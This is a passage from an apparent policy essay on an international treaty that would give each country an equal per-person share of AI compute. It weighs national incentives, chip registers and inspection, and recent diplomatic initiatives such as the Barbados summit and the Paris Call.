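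So a government can write national quotas in a common unit, with thresholds, exceptions and reporting duties. But nobody tested whether the rule's quotas worked, and the countries they restricted had never agreed to them. The rule relied on American control of the chip supply. Advocates of a treaty on equal shares would have to persuade the United States to use that control to limit its own compute.

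### What each side would want

American companies and the American government would have different objections. Companies want to use the chips they have paid for, which a ten-year transition mostly allows. The government would care more about the country's final share of compute.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. In their view, countries that host compute can tax it, regulate it and decide who uses it. They also think a clear democratic lead makes AI safer, since a close race would pressure democracies to cut corners. They want the United States to build data centres with its allies, partly because American electricity supplies and local politics will limit how much it can build at home.

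Their plan would spread compute to more countries, but equal shares per person would defeat its purpose. The United States and the allies the plan names (the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia) have at least 80% of the world's AI compute today but only about 13% of its people. China has 17% of the people. With equal shares per person, the coalition would have less compute than China unless it included India, which would raise the coalition's share of compute to about 31%.

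Delay only changes when China overtakes the United States. China's allocation becomes the larger one in 2035 if shares are equal in 2036, and in 2046 if they are equal in 2050. An American president who expected AI to settle the balance of power by 2035 might accept the later date, because the compute would matter less by then. But other countries would have the same forecast, so they would see little value in a promise of equal shares in 2050.

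A ceiling on training runs would weaken the Carnegie argument. If inspectors could confirm that nobody was training more dangerous models, a smaller lead would create less pressure to take risks. The lead would still matter for military planning and economic growth, which both depend on how many copies of existing models a country can run.

Leading countries do have some reasons to share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe four:

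- Countries might accept safety rules in return for access to AI, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered help with civilian nuclear technology.
- A country that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing a race, and so less reason to take risks to win it.
- Some shared tools protect everyone. The United States gives even China data on the positions of satellites so that they don't collide.
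- Sharing can win allies and customers.

Most of these reasons favour help that the leading country can attach conditions to or withdraw. Contraction and convergence would instead give every country a permanent right to a share of compute. The United States would lose its leverage over the recipients, who would have much less reason to fear that it might use AI to coerce them. Dennis and colleagues discuss the danger of such coercion, and also warn that a country that plans around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable if the donor withdraws them.

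Sharing may even intensify competition. Dennis and colleagues cite some models in which a country that is far behind may not race, but may start if help narrows the gap. The formula narrows the gap on a published schedule, with the United States going from five times as much compute as China to about two and a half times as much after five years. Whether China would race depends mostly on whether the treaty also limited how it could use its chips.

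**China** might welcome a treaty that cut the American share to 4%, but it would have to accept a limit of its own and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories produced only 1–4% as much AI computing power as American companies did in 2025, although China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. The Chinese government would gain from a cap if it expected to stay short of chips, but if it expected its factories to catch up, it would prefer to wait and then use its cheap and plentiful power.

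**Middle powers** would disagree among themselves. The European Union's share would barely change, but some of the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider most attractive for new data centres have few people. If 20 million H100 equivalents were divided equally per person, Canada would get about 96,000 and Finland about 13,500. One of the large data centres that the European Union has promised would hold about 100,000 chips, which Finland could host under a shared European allowance but not under its own. India has both good prospects and a huge population, so it is the country most likely to champion the formula, as it did for carbon in 1995.

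Poorer countries would gain the most in theory, but they would have to rely on the United States to keep a promise for ten years or more. Many also need electricity and affordable access to AI sooner than they need a right to chips. A smaller benefit that arrived immediately could be worth more to them.

Scher and colleagues expect countries to agree out of fear, rather than because the terms are fair. Under their plan, the United States and China would stop racing to build superintelligence because both believed it threatened their survival, and would then use their influence to bring in everyone else. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that the United States would give up its technological lead. If the fear of superintelligence became strong enough, a gradual transition might help countries settle how to divide the remaining compute, but it couldn't replace that fear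 as a reason to sign.

### Counting, inspecting and responding

A treaty on national shares would need a register of the type, owner and location of every AI chip above some minimum size. Factories would report new chips, owners would report sales and moves, and inspectors would confirm when someone scrapped a chip. The 2025 American rule required much of this from companies that wanted a general licence, including reports on installation, security in transit and rules for disposal.

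Old chips are harder to register than new ones because they have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues would look for them using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity-use data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can limit frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

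A cap on chips would be the easiest to check, and it would let companies keep their models and data secret because inspectors would only need to count the hardware, whereas a limit on FLOP would require meters to measure computation.

The count would have to be accurate enough to show whether countries were keeping to the schedule. If the cap stayed at 20 million H100 equivalents and countries reached equal shares in 2036, the American allowance would fall by 1.4 million a year. If the register missed 200,000 chips, 1% of the total, other governments could still tell whether the United States had made its yearly cut. If equal shares came in 2050 instead, the yearly cut would be about 590,000, and the same error could hide a third of it. For a small country, 200,000 missing chips could be several times its entire allowance. Slower convergence therefore makes cheating harder to spot, at least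 early on, when trust is lowest.

A country that exceeded its share could first buy allowances from others. If it didn't, the treaty could subtract the excess plus a penalty from its next allowance. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, a country that missed its target had to make up the difference plus 30% in the next period. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and left the protocol instead.

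Withholding new chips would be a stronger response, because a country without new supplies would soon fall behind. Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans, and propose that members disrupt dangerous AI projects if necessary. But most of the companies that control the advanced chip supply are in the United States or in countries that depend on it for their defence. Those countries could withhold chips from almost anyone except the United States, which would have to make the largest cut.

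A long transition is harder to justify because it would give the United States a new opportunity to leave every year, and no other country could do much about it. Smaller steps would at least let each side check that the other had kept its word before taking the next one. For that to work, the United States would need something in return each year, such as access for inspectors in China or continued limits on Chinese training runs. The basic formula doesn't include such an exchange, so negotiators would have to add one.

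### What governments are discussing now

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight, and support for countries that need help to apply them. None of these would limit or divide the world's compute. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to oversee most of the work.

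The Paris Call, a declaration that France published two weeks earlier, begins by supporting AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Its main commitments, as reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), concern shutdown mechanisms, outside testing and warnings about serious incidents, not national shares of compute. Critics say it lacks means of enforcement, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. By the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. He wanted to make accepting its principles a condition of market access, which would give countries with many customers some leverage over countries with many chips.

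Other recent efforts also focus on safety rules. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. That month, several technology executives brought together by President Donald Trump signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

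The Barbados summit produced one proposal about compute. Participants asked governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This would set a minimum without capping anyone's compute. Providing one H100 equivalent for every 10,000 people outside the United States, China and the European Union would take about 610,000, or 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The United States could supply all of them and still have more than 70% of the total.
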